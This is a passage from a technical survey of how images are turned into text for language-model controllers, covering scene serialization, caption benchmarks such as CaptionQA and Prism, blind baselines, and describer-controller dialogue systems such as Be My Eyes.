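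VLMs can also return coordinates, but they may be bad at it. *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which a VLM had to say which of nine cells in a photo contained an object. When the answer options were pixel coordinates, the accuracy of one small model, InternVL3-2B, fell by 32.5 points. When the coordinates were in the question and the model had to name the object there, its accuracy fell by only 8 points. This suggests asking a VLM what is at a given place and using a detector to measure positions.

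A scene graph records how objects relate to each other, which boxes alone don't show. If a person's box overlaps a helmet's, the person may be wearing the helmet or carrying it. In *Compile Scene Graphs with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), each object has an identifier and a box, and a separate list links the objects, for example `person.1`, `wearing`, `helmet.3`. JSON repeats its field names for every object, which makes the text long. *SceneGraphVLM* (2026) uses a more compact notation that holds the same information in text shorter by a factor of 1.17 to 1.24.

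*GraphPilot* (Schmidt, Enzweiler and Valada, 2025) compared formats for relations by giving a driving model descriptions of the surrounding traffic in prose, compact text and two structured formats, JSON and YAML. When the descriptions included only road users and their relations, the average driving scores were 41.2 for prose, 42.6 for both compact text and JSON, and 43.7 for YAML. Compact text used 69 tokens and JSON used 409. Adding lanes, junctions and traffic lights lowered the average score in every format. These differences are small, given that the same model scored 42.9 with no description, with a standard deviation of 2.3 between runs. The model also received camera images, so it depended less on the text than a text-only controller would.

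A language model may fail to work out the layout of a scene even when the text gives exact positions. *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 3,892 spatial questions about scenes they received only as text, with distances and angles included. The best model tested, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 59.46, compared with 74.42 for people and 27.30 for random guessing. It scored 96.30 on ordinary questions about real places, but only 44.50 on questions about the overall layout of a scene, where people scored 80.00.

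### How complete a list of screen elements is

A controller can use a list of screen elements only if the list includes the element it needs. *ScreenParse* (Gurbuz, Hong and colleagues, 2026) defines the full task as finding every visible element, with its box, its type (one of 55, such as a button) and any text it contains. Models were scored on how closely the area covered by their boxes matched the area covered by the correct ones, where 1 is a perfect match. On web pages, Qwen3-VL-8B, a general VLM, scored 0.294, and OmniParser V2, a widely used screen parser, scored 0.270. The paper's own model, which is much smaller than Qwen3-VL-8B and was trained on complete lists, scored 0.606. On screenshots from desktop software, which differed from its training data, it scored 0.251, lower than OmniParser's 0.361.

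Software can sometimes get the list without looking at the screen. Android keeps a tree of interface elements for accessibility tools, and *Do LLMs Need to See Everything?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested phone agents with either this tree alone or the tree and a screenshot. GPT-4o completed 26.7 percent of 75 everyday tasks with the tree alone and 32.0 percent with both, while o4-mini completed 29.3 and 33.3 percent. Screenshots made the runs about 25 times as expensive. The most common failure, in about a third of tasks, was that the agent couldn't retrieve the interface tree. A screenshot didn't solve this, because the agent still had no element to act on. Both models are old by now, but a newer one would have the same problem.

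### A program that does the arithmetic

Xu and Sankar (2026), in *Free the Language Model From the Vision Encoder*, tested whether a text-only model with a good serialized scene could compete with a VLM that received the picture. They used images from a robot's front camera on a university campus. For each image, a program generated one multiple-choice question with three options. The questions covered five topics:

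- how many objects of a given type are visible
- whether the nearest one is on the left, in the centre or on the right
- which type of object is nearest
- whether the nearest object of a type is under 5 metres away, 5 to 15, or over 15
- which object is closest to the robot's path

Xu and Sankar used an unmodified Qwen2.5 as the text-only model, which they call the reader. They compared it with Qwen2.5-VL, a VLM with a language model of the same size. The blind baseline, which had the question and options but no scene, had an accuracy of about 0.41, compared with 0.33 for guessing.

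To find the objects, Xu and Sankar fine-tuned two YOLO11 detectors on recordings from the same dataset and tested them only on recordings they hadn't trained on. The system accepted an object if one detector gave it a score of at least 0.50 or both gave it at least 0.35. A third detector, which can search for any named object, was less reliable. In early trials it reported 86 benches in an image that had none. The system therefore used it only for types of object that the first two had missed completely, and marked its additions as uncertain.

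The system then estimated each object's distance in four ways. It used the point where the object meets the ground, the difference between the robot's two cameras, the object's apparent height, and a neural network that estimates depth from a single image. The height method is easy to follow with the bollard from the earlier photo. For a camera with focal length f in pixels, an object that is H metres tall and h pixels high in the image is at distance

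r = f · H / h

If f is 3,000 and bollards are typically 1 metre tall, a box 652 pixels high gives a distance of 3,000 × 1 / 652 = 4.6 metres. A bollard of unusual height would make this estimate wrong, so the system took the median of the four estimates. With estimates of 4.5, 4.6, 4.6 and 9.0 metres, the median is still 4.6.

An earlier version of the system gave the reader distances as numbers. Xu and Sankar examined 98 wrong answers about the nearest object's distance and found that the detected scene supported the right answer in 54 of them. In those cases, the reader received a distance such as 4.2 metres but still picked the wrong range. It handled noisy detections fairly well but was poor at arithmetic over clean numbers.

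They therefore had the serializer, the program that writes the scene as text, compute everything it could. It counts the objects, finds the nearest, and turns 4.6 metres into "under 5 m" and a bearing within 15 degrees of straight ahead into "centre". The reader only has to find the relevant line and deal with whatever is ambiguous. The serializer lists every object only for counting questions, which cuts the typical text for other question types from 1,842 characters to about 720.

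### What the serialized scene gained

Xu and Sankar first compared formats using human annotations in place of detector output, to rule out perception errors. On the questions they used for development, their preregistered format scored 0.955, an older one 0.857 and a prose caption 0.804. All three had the same underlying content, so the 0.151 difference between the preregistered format and the caption came from the wording and organisation of the text.

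The main test used 1,328 newly generated questions and a criterion for success fixed in advance. With real detectors, the text-only system scored 0.7892 at 7B (7 billion parameters), against 0.7462 for the vision-language model (VLM). At 3B, the scores were 0.7673 and 0.6913. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gap at 7B runs from 0.0073 to 0.0690, so the advantage could be very small. With newer Qwen3 models, the text-only system led by 0.0595 at 4B, but the difference at 8B was too small to be clear.

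The text-only system's gains came from questions about distance and counting, where it led by 0.1890 and 0.1358 at 7B. It trailed by 0.0617 on which type of object was nearest. Precomputed ranges such as "under 5 m" mattered most. Replacing them with plain numbers removed 83 percent of the overall advantage at 7B and 71 percent at 3B. With only a raw list of objects, the text-only system trailed by 0.140.

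Smaller readers did well down to a point:

| Reader | With real detectors | With perfect perception | VLM for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.5143 | 0.6152 | 0.6114 (Moondream, 1.4B) |
| 1.5B | 0.7357 | 0.8660 | 0.6114 (Moondream, 1.4B) |
| 3B | 0.7673 | 0.9247 | 0.6913 (Qwen2.5-VL) |
| 7B | 0.7892 | 0.9699 | 0.7462 (Qwen2.5-VL) |

At 0.5B the advantage reversed, although the VLM in that comparison was nearly three times the reader's size. Even with perfect perception, the smallest reader evidently couldn't use the text well enough. Ndubuaku and colleagues got a similarly modest result when they gave their JSON records to the text-only Qwen3-0.6B. It scored 31.3 out of 100 on 256 questions about photos, and 22.2 when each record came from the wrong photo. Larger readers didn't consistently score higher there, so reader size can't fully explain the modest results.

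### How far the result carries

The main comparison gave the text route two advantages. Its detectors had been trained on images from the same campus, while the VLM had no such training. It also used two cameras, and the VLM received only one image. When Xu and Sankar trained both the 3B VLM and the 3B text reader on the same 16,000 questions, the text route was no longer more accurate. The VLM scored 0.8441 and the text reader 0.8396, a statistical tie.

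The serializer's vocabulary also has to be known in advance. Its distance ranges were exactly those in the questions, so the reader might have been just matching words. Xu and Sankar tested this by rewording every question and option. The lead persisted, at 0.0738 for the 7B reader and 0.0414 for the 3B reader, so matching words can't explain it. They also wrote 3,974 questions that needed different calculations, such as ranges divided at 7 and 22 metres. On these, the 7B reader still led by 0.0413 but scored only 0.5860, and the 3B reader had no clear lead.

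The original questions could be answered without a language model. A conventional statistical model, trained on the development questions, picked the right option from the serialized scene 82.45 percent of the time, more often than the 7B language model, which had not been trained for the task. On the reworded questions, the statistical model's accuracy fell to chance, while the language model scored 79.14 percent. The language model was mainly useful for handling unfamiliar wording.

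The test images came from the same recordings as the development images, though from different moments, so the study provides little evidence about other places. The text route also has no clear speed advantage. Detection and measurement took about 0.95 seconds per image, and the 7B reader then took 0.24 seconds per question. Ten questions about one image took 3.27 seconds in total, against 3.70 for a VLM that stored its processed image between questions.

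### Sending uncertainty through text

A detector's score depends partly on the object's size and the wording of the request, so a score of 0.31 for the bench does not mean a 31 percent chance that the bench is there. In *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture*, Soon and Hsieh (2026) found that the detector GroundingDINO's average score was 0.180 for small objects and 0.520 for large ones. For the same large objects, the average fell from 0.403 with a specific label such as "a dog" to 0.194 with "an object". Detections were right more often than their scores implied, especially for small objects. The distant bench may have a low score largely because it takes up so little of the photo.

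A cutoff such as 0.3 would therefore remove many small objects that the detector had located correctly. Lowering the cutoff for small objects barely helps, because it also lets in false detections. Even with the best cutoff for each object size, Soon and Hsieh found almost no improvement for small objects in F1, a measure that penalizes both missed objects and false detections.

Xu and Sankar replaced the scores with confidence tags. For example, "bike=3 (1 uncertain)" means that two detections are fairly secure and one is doubtful, so the language model can answer "two" or "three" depending on the options. Keeping doubtful objects in the text and marking them as uncertain worked better than deleting them, which lowered accuracy by 0.012 at 7B. Removing only the false detections would have raised accuracy by 0.059, but that requires knowing the right answers. The tags were evidently not accurate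 enough to identify which objects were false.

Borderline flags mark a different uncertainty, that a small error could put an object on the other side of a distance boundary. The bollard, at an estimated 4.6 metres, is just under the 5-metre boundary. Xu and Sankar measured the system's errors and found the value that 68 percent of them stayed below in each distance range. The serializer flags any estimate within that value of a boundary, so if the value were half a metre, it would flag anything between 4.5 and 5.5 metres. The reader then knows that "under 5 m" is a close call without comparing any numbers.

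When the serializer picks the nearest object, it also names a second choice. Its first choice was right for 61 percent of questions, and one of the two was right for 82 percent. If the first choice isn't among the options, the reader can try the second.

None of these devices helps with an object the detectors missed. In one of Xu and Sankar's examples, the question was how far away the nearest railing was, but the serialized scene contained no railing. The tags covered only the objects the system had found, so the reader had no warning that the list was incomplete. *GroundingPI* partly remedies this by returning the label with "None" in place of a box when the model finds no object of a requested type. The controller can then distinguish a failed search from one that was never run, though "None" may still be wrong.

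## What is lost when an image becomes text

A description leaves out most of the image, which matters only if the controller needs the missing details. Several research groups have measured how often it needs them by having a text-only model answer questions about images from descriptions alone.

### The limit in principle

Let X be an image, C a description of it, and Y the answer to a question about it. The mutual information I(Y; X) is the average amount, in bits, by which learning X reduces uncertainty about Y. One bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. If the describer works from the image and has no other information about Y, then

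I(Y; C) ≤ I(Y; X)

The description can't give the controller more information about the answer than the image contains. It gives just as much if it keeps everything in the image that is relevant to the answer, whatever else it omits.

Suppose 12 different objects lie on a grid of 32 by 32 cells, and each is equally likely to be in any cell, regardless of where the others are. The grid has 1,024 (2¹⁰) cells, so specifying one object's position takes 10 bits, and specifying all 12 positions takes 120. A description that specifies only whether each object is in the left or right half of the grid conveys 1 bit per object, or 12 in total. The controller can't recover the other 108 bits by reasoning.

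The value of those 12 bits depends on the question. If the objects include a kettle and a lamp, the description shows whether the kettle is in the left half of the image but doesn't help determine whether it is in the upper half. It partly helps determine whether the kettle is further left than the lamp. Half the time, one is in the left half and the other in the right, so the answer is clear. Otherwise the controller has to guess, so it will be right about 75 percent of the time overall.

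Text could have carried all 120 bits here, in a list of well under a hundred tokens with entries such as "kettle 17, 5". But a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, with 8 bits for each pixel's three colour values, takes up about 1.2 million bits. A description of 400 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can convey at most 400 × log₂ 100,000, or about 6,600 bits. Much of the difference is noise and repetition that nobody would ask about, but some of it is detail that someone might.

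The inequality limits the information available to a model, not how well the model uses it. A text-only model that reasons well can therefore outscore a weaker VLM that has the image, as happened in some of Xu and Sankar's tests.

### Writing before anyone has asked

A caption written without knowing the question has to serve whatever question comes later. In *CAPWAP*, Fisch, Lee and colleagues (2020) give the example of a photo of a bus. The caption "There is a green bus" is accurate but useless to someone who wants to know where the bus is going. They prefer "At least three people are boarding the #14 bus to Bembridge", which answers that question and two others. But this caption leaves out the colour, so it can't answer the one question that the first caption could.

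Fisch and colleagues state the captioner's goal as an average over future questions. For an image x, the best caption c is the one that maximizes

E[R(c, q, a)]

where q and a are a question and answer drawn from those that users are likely to have about x, and R measures how accurately a question-answering model can answer q from c alone. The best caption therefore depends on the audience. Blind people who photograph things around them often need fine details to make a decision, which ordinary captions rarely include. When Fisch and colleagues trained captioners on the questions of a particular group of users, the captions led to up to 3.8 times as many exactly correct answers as captions from a model trained on generic examples. The captioner was still guessing, but it had better grounds for its guesses.

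A question-conditioned description avoids the guesswork. If the describer is given the question about the kettle's height on the grid, "The kettle is in the upper half" conveys everything the controller needs, and the describer can omit the other 119 bits. But the next question probably needs another description. Be My Eyes, for example, lets the controller and the describer exchange messages over several turns. The describer also has to identify what information the question requires. If it simply answers the question, it does the controller's reasoning as well as describing the image.

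### Measuring a description by the answers it supports

*Prism* (Qiao, Duan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the protocol that most later studies follow. A VLM describes the image, and a text-only model, here called the reader, answers the question from the description alone. If the reader and the instructions stay the same while the VLM changes, differences in accuracy reflect differences in the descriptions. *Prism*'s reader was GPT-3.5, and its main benchmark was MMStar, whose questions are meant to be unanswerable without the image.

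The study compared two instructions for the describer. The generic one was to describe objects, relationships, locations and text. The other added a hint about what to look for, which the reader wrote from the question's text alone. For a question about the value of the smallest bar in a chart, the hint would be "the heights of all bars and their values". The hint does not repeat the question, so the describer supplies evidence and the reader draws the conclusion.

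With the hints, accuracy using GPT-4o's descriptions rose from 48.4 to 54.5 percent overall, and by 10 points on questions about fine detail. Models that were weaker at describing images made less use of the hints. With a version of LLaVA-NeXT that has a 13B language model, accuracy rose only from 41.2 to 41.8 percent overall and fell from 43.6 to 37.6 percent on mathematical questions. Given a hint to describe the length, texture and colour of a man's hair, a 7B version wrote about a coach's shirt and trousers.

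Qiao and colleagues also tested different readers on the same descriptions. The table gives accuracy in percent for the best describer and one of the weakest.

| Describer | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 3 70B | DeepSeek-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.7 | 56.9 | 59.3 | 57.8 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 38.5 | 38.3 | 38.5 | 35 |

Better readers got more out of GPT-4o's descriptions but no more out of LLaVA's, presumably because the details they needed weren't there.

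When GPT-4o both described the images and answered from its descriptions, it scored 61 percent, against 61.6 when it answered from the images directly. For that model and those questions, converting images to text barely lowered the score. For small VLMs, it could even help. LLaVA-v1.5-7B scored 33.1 percent by itself, while GPT-3.5 scored 38.5 percent using LLaVA's descriptions. All these models are long out of date, but the protocol is still in use, for instance in CapRL, a method for training models to describe images.

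Another experiment from 2024 gave much less uniform results. It was reported in the paper that introduced Blink, the set of tasks people can do at a glance on which VipAct was later tested. GPT-4V wrote detailed captions without seeing the questions, including the positions of any circles drawn on the images, and a text-only GPT-4 then answered from the captions. On MMBench, a general benchmark, the text-only model scored 5.7 points higher than GPT-4V did with the images. On MMMU, a set of college-level problems, it scored 47.2 percent, 9.6 points lower than GPT-4V. On Blink it did no better than guessing. GPT-4V itself scored only 51.3 percent on Blink with the images, where guessing gives 38.1 and people score 95.7, so its captions could hardly have contained much of what the questions required.

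### CaptionQA

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CaptionQA*, built a benchmark specifically to find out how well a caption can replace its image. Most visual benchmarks ask one or two questions about each picture, which a caption may answer by luck. CaptionQA has 33,027 multiple-choice questions about only 657 images, an average of 50.3 per image. They cover four domains:

- **Natural:** 10,445 questions about photographs
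- **Document:** 7,422 about forms, reports, slides and similar pages
- **E-commerce:** 5,886 about product pages
- **Embodied AI:** 9,274 about scenes of the kind a robot might have to act in

For each domain, people and GPT-5 together listed the kinds of information that applications need. Three OpenAI models then wrote questions for each kind. The 657 images were probably enough to rank the tested models, since the ranking settled after 20 to 40 images per domain.

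The reader, Qwen2.5-72B, receives a caption, a question and the answer options, and for anything other than a yes-or-no question it can also choose "Cannot answer from the caption". A right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer 0. With K ordinary options, "cannot answer" scores

1/K + 0.05

For four options this is 0.30, slightly more than the 0.25 average from random guessing. A caption that omits a detail therefore scores higher than one that gets it wrong.

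Yang and colleagues also had seven of the VLMs answer the same questions directly from the images. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell when the reader answered from each VLM's caption instead. The last column is the mean of the four domains.

| Model | Natural | Document | E-commerce | Embodied AI | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.30 | 6.72 | 4.96 | 13.81 | 9.2 |
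| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.02 | 10.11 | 5.03 | 15.78 | 10.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.39 | 8.47 | 8.80 | 29.06 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 12.09 | 10.06 | 4.87 | 16.96 | 11.0 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 17.12 | 7.79 | 6.62 | 24.86 | 14.1 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 22.41 | 18.49 | 14.51 | 27.49 | 20.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 34.14 | 28.73 | 24.97 | 41.81 | 32.4 |

The first three models are proprietary and the rest are open. Product pages lose the least, probably because much of what matters on them is already text.

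A model's ability to answer questions about images did not reliably predict the quality of its captions. The scores of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and LLaVA-OneVision-7B differed by 1.1 points with the images and by 17.2 points when a reader had only their captions. (The 32-point difference in the paper's abstract is between GPT-5 and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which were already about 9 points apart with the images.) Someone choosing a model to describe images for a text-only controller should therefore compare how well a reader can answer questions from each model's captions, since ordinary visual benchmarks would have rated Claude and LLaVA as nearly equal.

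The size of the gaps is less certain. GPT-5 answered close to 98 percent of the questions correctly from the images, but it had helped to write and check those questions. A question entered the benchmark without human review only if GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both chose the intended answer. This probably inflated the two models' scores with images, and therefore their gaps. The reader was also a different model from the VLM that answered from the image, which may account for some of the lost points.

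### Details that captions leave out

A longer caption helps only up to a point. Yang and colleagues first asked for very short captions, which averaged 21 words. The prompt "Describe this image in detail" produced 317 words on average and raised accuracy by 33.8 points. A request for a very long caption produced 471 words and raised accuracy by only another 0.35 points.

They also tried giving the VLM the whole list of topics that the questions might cover, but this was evidently no substitute for the actual question. Accuracy was 10.8 points lower than with the request for a very long caption, and it fell in 23 of 25 categories. The VLMs tended to write just a brief phrase for each topic on the list.

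The next table shows scores for selected categories, averaged over 24 VLMs that were told to describe the image in detail. The last column shows how often, in percent, the reader chose "cannot answer".

| Kind of information | Score | Cannot answer |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs: the scene as a whole | 82.3 | 14.7 |
| Photographs: attributes, including counts | 69.0 | 32.5 |
| Photographs: spatial relations | 62.8 | 30.6 |
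| Documents: content | 79.0 | 20.6 |
| Documents: layout and structure | 64.7 | 23.7 |
| Product pages: text in the image | 83.5 | 17.7 |
| Robot scenes: objects and their properties | 65.3 | 36.7 |

Within these groups, scores were lower for finer details. In photographs, colour and size scored about 75, but texture and material scored only 55. Relative position scored 58, orientation 52 and distance 45. On product pages, captions usually included the brand name (85) but often missed the specifications (65). Some of these questions may be hard even with the image, so the low scores may not be due to captioning alone.

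One of the hardest questions was whether the canopy above a scooter was open or closed. It was open, but none of the VLMs wrote a caption that led the reader to the right answer. Few people would mention that detail either unless asked.

### Scores from 2026

Newer describers do somewhat better, according to Ji, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum-Coupled Rubric Adaptation for Detailed Image Captioning*. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B by rewarding captions that met a list of criteria for each image, then tested it with Prism's protocol. The describer never received the questions. These were its scores before and after training:

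| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CaptionQA | 80.41 | 84.24 |
| DocVQA (documents) | 69.18 | 79.05 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 61.28 | 64.12 |
| TextVQA (writing in photographs) | 58.00 | 58.33 |
| Blink | 47.05 | 50.10 |

The other describers in the comparison scored between 81.05 and 83.28 on CaptionQA. The paper's reader may differ from the one Yang and colleagues used, so it's safer to compare these scores with each other than with the earlier ones.

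Captions of documents improved by almost 10 points, but on Blink even the best describer, the larger Qwen3-VL-32B, reached only 50.94. This is still an improvement on the captions of 2024, which were no better than guessing. Many of Blink's tasks depend on exact points or small differences between pictures, which are hard to describe in a caption without knowing which ones matter.

### Not seen, not written, or not used

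If the controller gives a wrong answer about the bike-hire photo, which shows three bikes, the error could have arisen in any of three ways. The describer may have miscounted the bikes. It may have been able to count them but written "several bicycles". Or it may have written "three bicycles, one with a flat tyre", and the controller then told the user that all three were fit to ride.

Each failure has a different remedy, and a developer can begin to tell them apart by giving the describer the image and the question together. If it gets the answer wrong, the problem is perception, and a better describer or a specialist tool may help. If it gets the answer right, the developer can check whether the original description contains the necessary fact. If the fact is missing, the describer needs a more specific request. If the fact is there, the controller misused it, and a better controller or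 a clearer format may help.

The first test has a weakness, because a right answer shows that the describer can find a detail when asked about it, but not that it had picked up the detail while writing the caption. In one of Prism's examples, the question is where the rug in a living room is. A small describer wrote that a grey and white rug covered the floor, without saying which furniture it was near, and the reader wrongly placed it in front of the window. GPT-4o wrote that the rug extended partly under the sofa, which was the right answer. The small describer's caption doesn't show whether the describer missed the rug's position or just didn't mention it.

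Perception errors are common in small models. *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes 51.3 percent of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mistakes on MathVista, a benchmark of mathematical questions with images, to perception errors such as misjudging a curve or misreading a plot. The model worked from the images themselves in this test, and it would presumably make many of the same errors when describing images for a text-only model.

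Tu and colleagues then varied the size of the describer while a text-only reasoning model, an 8B version of DeepSeek-R1, answered visual reasoning problems from ViRL39K.

| Size of the Qwen2.5-VL describer | 3B | 7B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader's accuracy (%) | 66.1 | 70.4 | 75.1 | 75.3 |

The reader was the same throughout, so the 9.2-point rise must have come from the captions. The rise doesn't show whether the larger captioners detected more in the images or just included more in their captions. Beyond 32B, scores barely improved. The remaining errors could come from the reader or from details that both large captioners missed. By the paper's definition, the captioner receives the question as well as the image, so the result is only weak evidence about captions written without the question.

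Most of the losses in CaptionQA seem to come from information the captions left out. The VLMs it compared could answer the great majority of the questions when given both the image and the question. Even LLaVA-OneVision-7B, whose captions lost the most, answered almost 90 percent correctly this way.

Yang and colleagues divide the losses differently, according to how much a longer caption helps. When captions grew from very short to detailed, scores for document structure and the text on product pages rose 41 to 56 points. They call these cases verbalization bottlenecks, where the describer had the information but hadn't written it. Scores in the robot-scene categories rose only 6 to 34 points. They call these information bottlenecks and suggest that current models don't understand such scenes well enough. This second label is doubtful for the strongest models. GPT-5's captions of robot scenes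 scored 13.81 points lower than its own answers from the images, so it could evidently extract many of the missing details when a question pointed to them.

Errors by the language model that reads the description are the easiest to overlook, because a poor description would make the final answer wrong in the same way. Qiao and colleagues gained 4.6 points by replacing GPT-3.5 with Llama 3 70B as the reader while keeping GPT-4o's descriptions the same. Xu and Sankar's reader also made errors when sorting plain distances into ranges.

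### What the reader could have answered without a description

A reader can get many questions right without any description. It may have learned that fire engines are usually red, or only one of the options may make sense. The question may contain most of the necessary facts, as in a geometry problem that states the lengths in words. The question and its answer may also have been in the reader's training data. The blind baseline measures the combined effect of these factors. Without it, an evaluation credits the caption for answers the reader would have given anyway.

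If B is the blind baseline, S the score with descriptions and V the score with images, the share of the image's contribution that survives in the text is

(S − B) / (V − B)

Suppose a system scores 75 percent from captions and 90 percent from images. If its blind baseline, its score with neither, is 30 percent, the captions preserve 45 of the 60 points the images add, or 75 percent. If the baseline is 60 percent, they preserve only 15 of 30 points, or half. The baseline should come from the same reader under the same rules. If the reader may decline to answer when it has no description but must guess when it has a poor one, the poor description will look better than it is.

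Researchers can also remove the questions that a model answers correctly without the image. When Qiao and colleagues did this, and also removed questions that had probably appeared in training data, GPT-4o's score fell from 62.8 to 45.9 percent on MMMU and from 82.2 to 59.7 percent on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams. Such filters can overcorrect, because they remove questions that models answered correctly by chance and leave those that models tend to guess wrong. LLaVA-v1.5-7B's score on AI2D fell from 55.5 to 17.8 percent, below the 25 percent expected from random guessing among four options.

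For CaptionQA, Yang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B attempt every question ten times without the image, with the options in a new order each time. They discarded questions it answered correctly noticeably more often than chance. When they gave the reader an empty caption, it chose "cannot answer" about 93 percent of the time.

Captions with almost no useful content can still score about 30 on CaptionQA, because "cannot answer" earns points. The reader answered only 2.56 percent of the questions correctly from the long captions of documents by Mistral Small, an open model, and chose "cannot answer" for nearly all the rest, yet those captions scored 30.75. LLaVA-OneVision-7B's short captions of documents scored 38.28, which is more than a third of the maximum but only about 8 points above Mistral Small's score.

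Other results are harder to interpret because they lack a baseline. Tu and colleagues' comparison of describers includes no score for the reader without a caption, so it's unclear how much of the 66.1 percent with the smallest describer depended on the description. The result in which captions beat GPT-4V on MMBench has the same problem, since some of that benchmark's questions may not have needed an image.

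A stricter control is to give the reader a description of the wrong image, which also rules out any benefit from the description's format or from facts true of most photos. When Ndubuaku and colleagues applied this control, only 9.1 points of their small reader's score depended on having a description of the right image.

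## Asking the describer again

When the first description lacks a detail, the controller can ask the describer for it. Suppose a user photographs an electric heater found in a loft and asks whether it is safe to switch on. The describer returns "a white fan heater on a wooden floor". The controller asks about the cable, the describer reports that its outer sleeve has split near the plug, and the controller advises against using the heater.

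How much a dialogue can recover depends on the questions. A reply with N possible values carries at most log₂ N bits, so T replies carry at most T · log₂ N. On the earlier grid of 1,024 cells, ten yes-or-no questions are enough to find the kettle if each one halves the number of cells where it could be. The question "Is it in the top left cell?" yields only about 0.01 bits on average, because the answer is nearly always no.

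### Be My Eyes

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Be My Eyes*, built a system around such conversations. In the main tests, the describer is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small VLM, and the controller is either DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-4o with its image input unused. A question goes through these steps:

1. System prompts tell each model its own role and the other's, including the fact that the controller can't see.
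2. The describer alone receives the image and the question.
3. The controller usually opens by asking the describer for details of both.
4. The describer passes on the question and describes the image.
5. The controller reasons about the reply, then asks for more or proposes an answer. The two continue for up to five turns.
6. The describer gives the final answer, based on the conversation.

The last step is unusual, since in most systems the controller writes the answer. Here the describer writes it, and can first check the controller's conclusion against the image. But the describer is the weaker reasoner, so it could overrule a sound argument.

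In one example, the task is to identify a plant in a botanical drawing. By itself, the describer mistook the long, narrow leaves for grass. In the conversation, its first description also mentioned that the plant looked aquatic or semi-aquatic, and GPT-4o used that clue to correctly choose the sedge family.

### Teaching the describer to converse

Untrained VLMs sometimes strayed from their role or sent redundant messages, so Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the describer on sample conversations. They took computer-generated charts, diagrams and figures from a public collection and had GPT-4o write questions about them. GPT-4o answered each question in three ways: from the text alone, from the text and image together, and by playing both describer and controller in a conversation. They treated its answer from the text and image as correct. For each question, they sampled up to eight conversations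 and kept one that reached this answer.

They discarded questions that GPT-4o could answer without the image, and questions that none of the eight conversations solved. The unsolved ones typically involved images too complex or abstract to convey in text. This left 12,145 questions, each with a conversation, and the describer learned to reproduce its side: the descriptions, the replies to follow-up questions and the final answers. (Reinforcement learning of describers is a separate method.)

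Dropping the failed conversations makes sense because they are poor examples to imitate. But the filter also removes the images that are hardest to convey in text, so the describer gets little practice with them.

### How much the text route recovered

The table gives accuracy in percent with the trained Qwen describer. MMMU Pro is a harder version of MMMU that leaves out questions models could answer without the image. MathVision consists of problems from mathematics competitions.

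| | MMMU | MMMU Pro | MathVista | MathVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, no image | 54.8 | 36.8 | 37.1 | 42.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with describer | 67.4 | 57.2 | 72.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-4o, no image | 48.9 | 29.4 | 30.9 | 28.8 |
| GPT-4o, no image, with describer | 64.6 | 49.9 | 68.3 | 32.8 |
| GPT-4o with the image | 68.3 | 56.7 | 65.6 | 36.4 |
| Untrained describer alone | 54.0 | 39.8 | 65.1 | 27.4 |
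| Share of GPT-4o's gain recovered | 81% | 75% | 108% | 53% |

With the describer, DeepSeek-R1 gained 12.6 points on MMMU and 20.4 on MMMU Pro, and it beat GPT-4o on every benchmark except MMMU. Much of its 12.1-point lead on MathVision comes from its skill at mathematics, though, since it was already 6.2 points ahead of GPT-4o without any image.

The last row applies the formula from the previous section to GPT-4o, which Huang and colleagues tested without the image, with a describer and with the image itself. On MMMU, the share is

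(64.6 − 48.9) / (68.3 − 48.9) = 15.7 / 19.4 ≈ 0.81

With InternVL3-8B as the describer, the shares were similar, at 71, 74, 115 and 54 percent.

These shares are an imperfect measure of how much image information text can convey, because GPT-4o uses its own vision in one condition and Qwen's in the other. Each share reflects any difference between the two models' vision as well as the loss from converting the image to text, so it can exceed 100 percent. On MathVista, the trained describer scored 67.7 by itself, more than GPT-4o with the image, and adding GPT-4o as controller raised this by only 0.6. The MathVision share is also sensitive to small changes in score, since the image adds just 7.6 points there.

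A fairer test has the same model write the description and answer from it, as GPT-4o did for Qiao and colleagues. *Perception or Reasoning?* (2026) ran this test on four VLMs, which wrote their descriptions without seeing the question. Even with no follow-up questions, their mean accuracy was only 0.1 to 3.4 points lower than when they answered from the image. How much of the image's contribution was lost depends on how accurate the models are with neither the image nor a description.

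The describer can also be a specialist model. With Lingshu-7B, a medical VLM, as the describer, DeepSeek-R1's score on MMMU's medical questions rose from 56.0 to 76.7, close to GPT-4o's 78.0. The sample conversations included no specifically medical data.

### What the follow-up questions added

Huang and colleagues also ran the system with a single turn, in which the describer could reply only once. These results are for GPT-4o as the controller:

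| | MMMU | MMMU Pro | MathVista | MathVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained describer, several turns | 62.7 | 49.1 | 65.1 | 30.6 |
| Trained describer, one turn | 64.0 | 48.3 | 67.2 | 31.0 |
| Trained describer, several turns | 64.6 | 49.9 | 68.3 | 32.8 |

On MMMU, the system gained 15.1 of its 15.7 points over the blind baseline without any follow-up questions. The additional turns added 0.6 points there and at most 1.8 on other benchmarks. These differences may not come from the follow-up questions, because in the single-turn version the controller gives the final answer. The describer has the original question from the start, so its first reply can focus on the relevant details, which leaves less for later turns to add.

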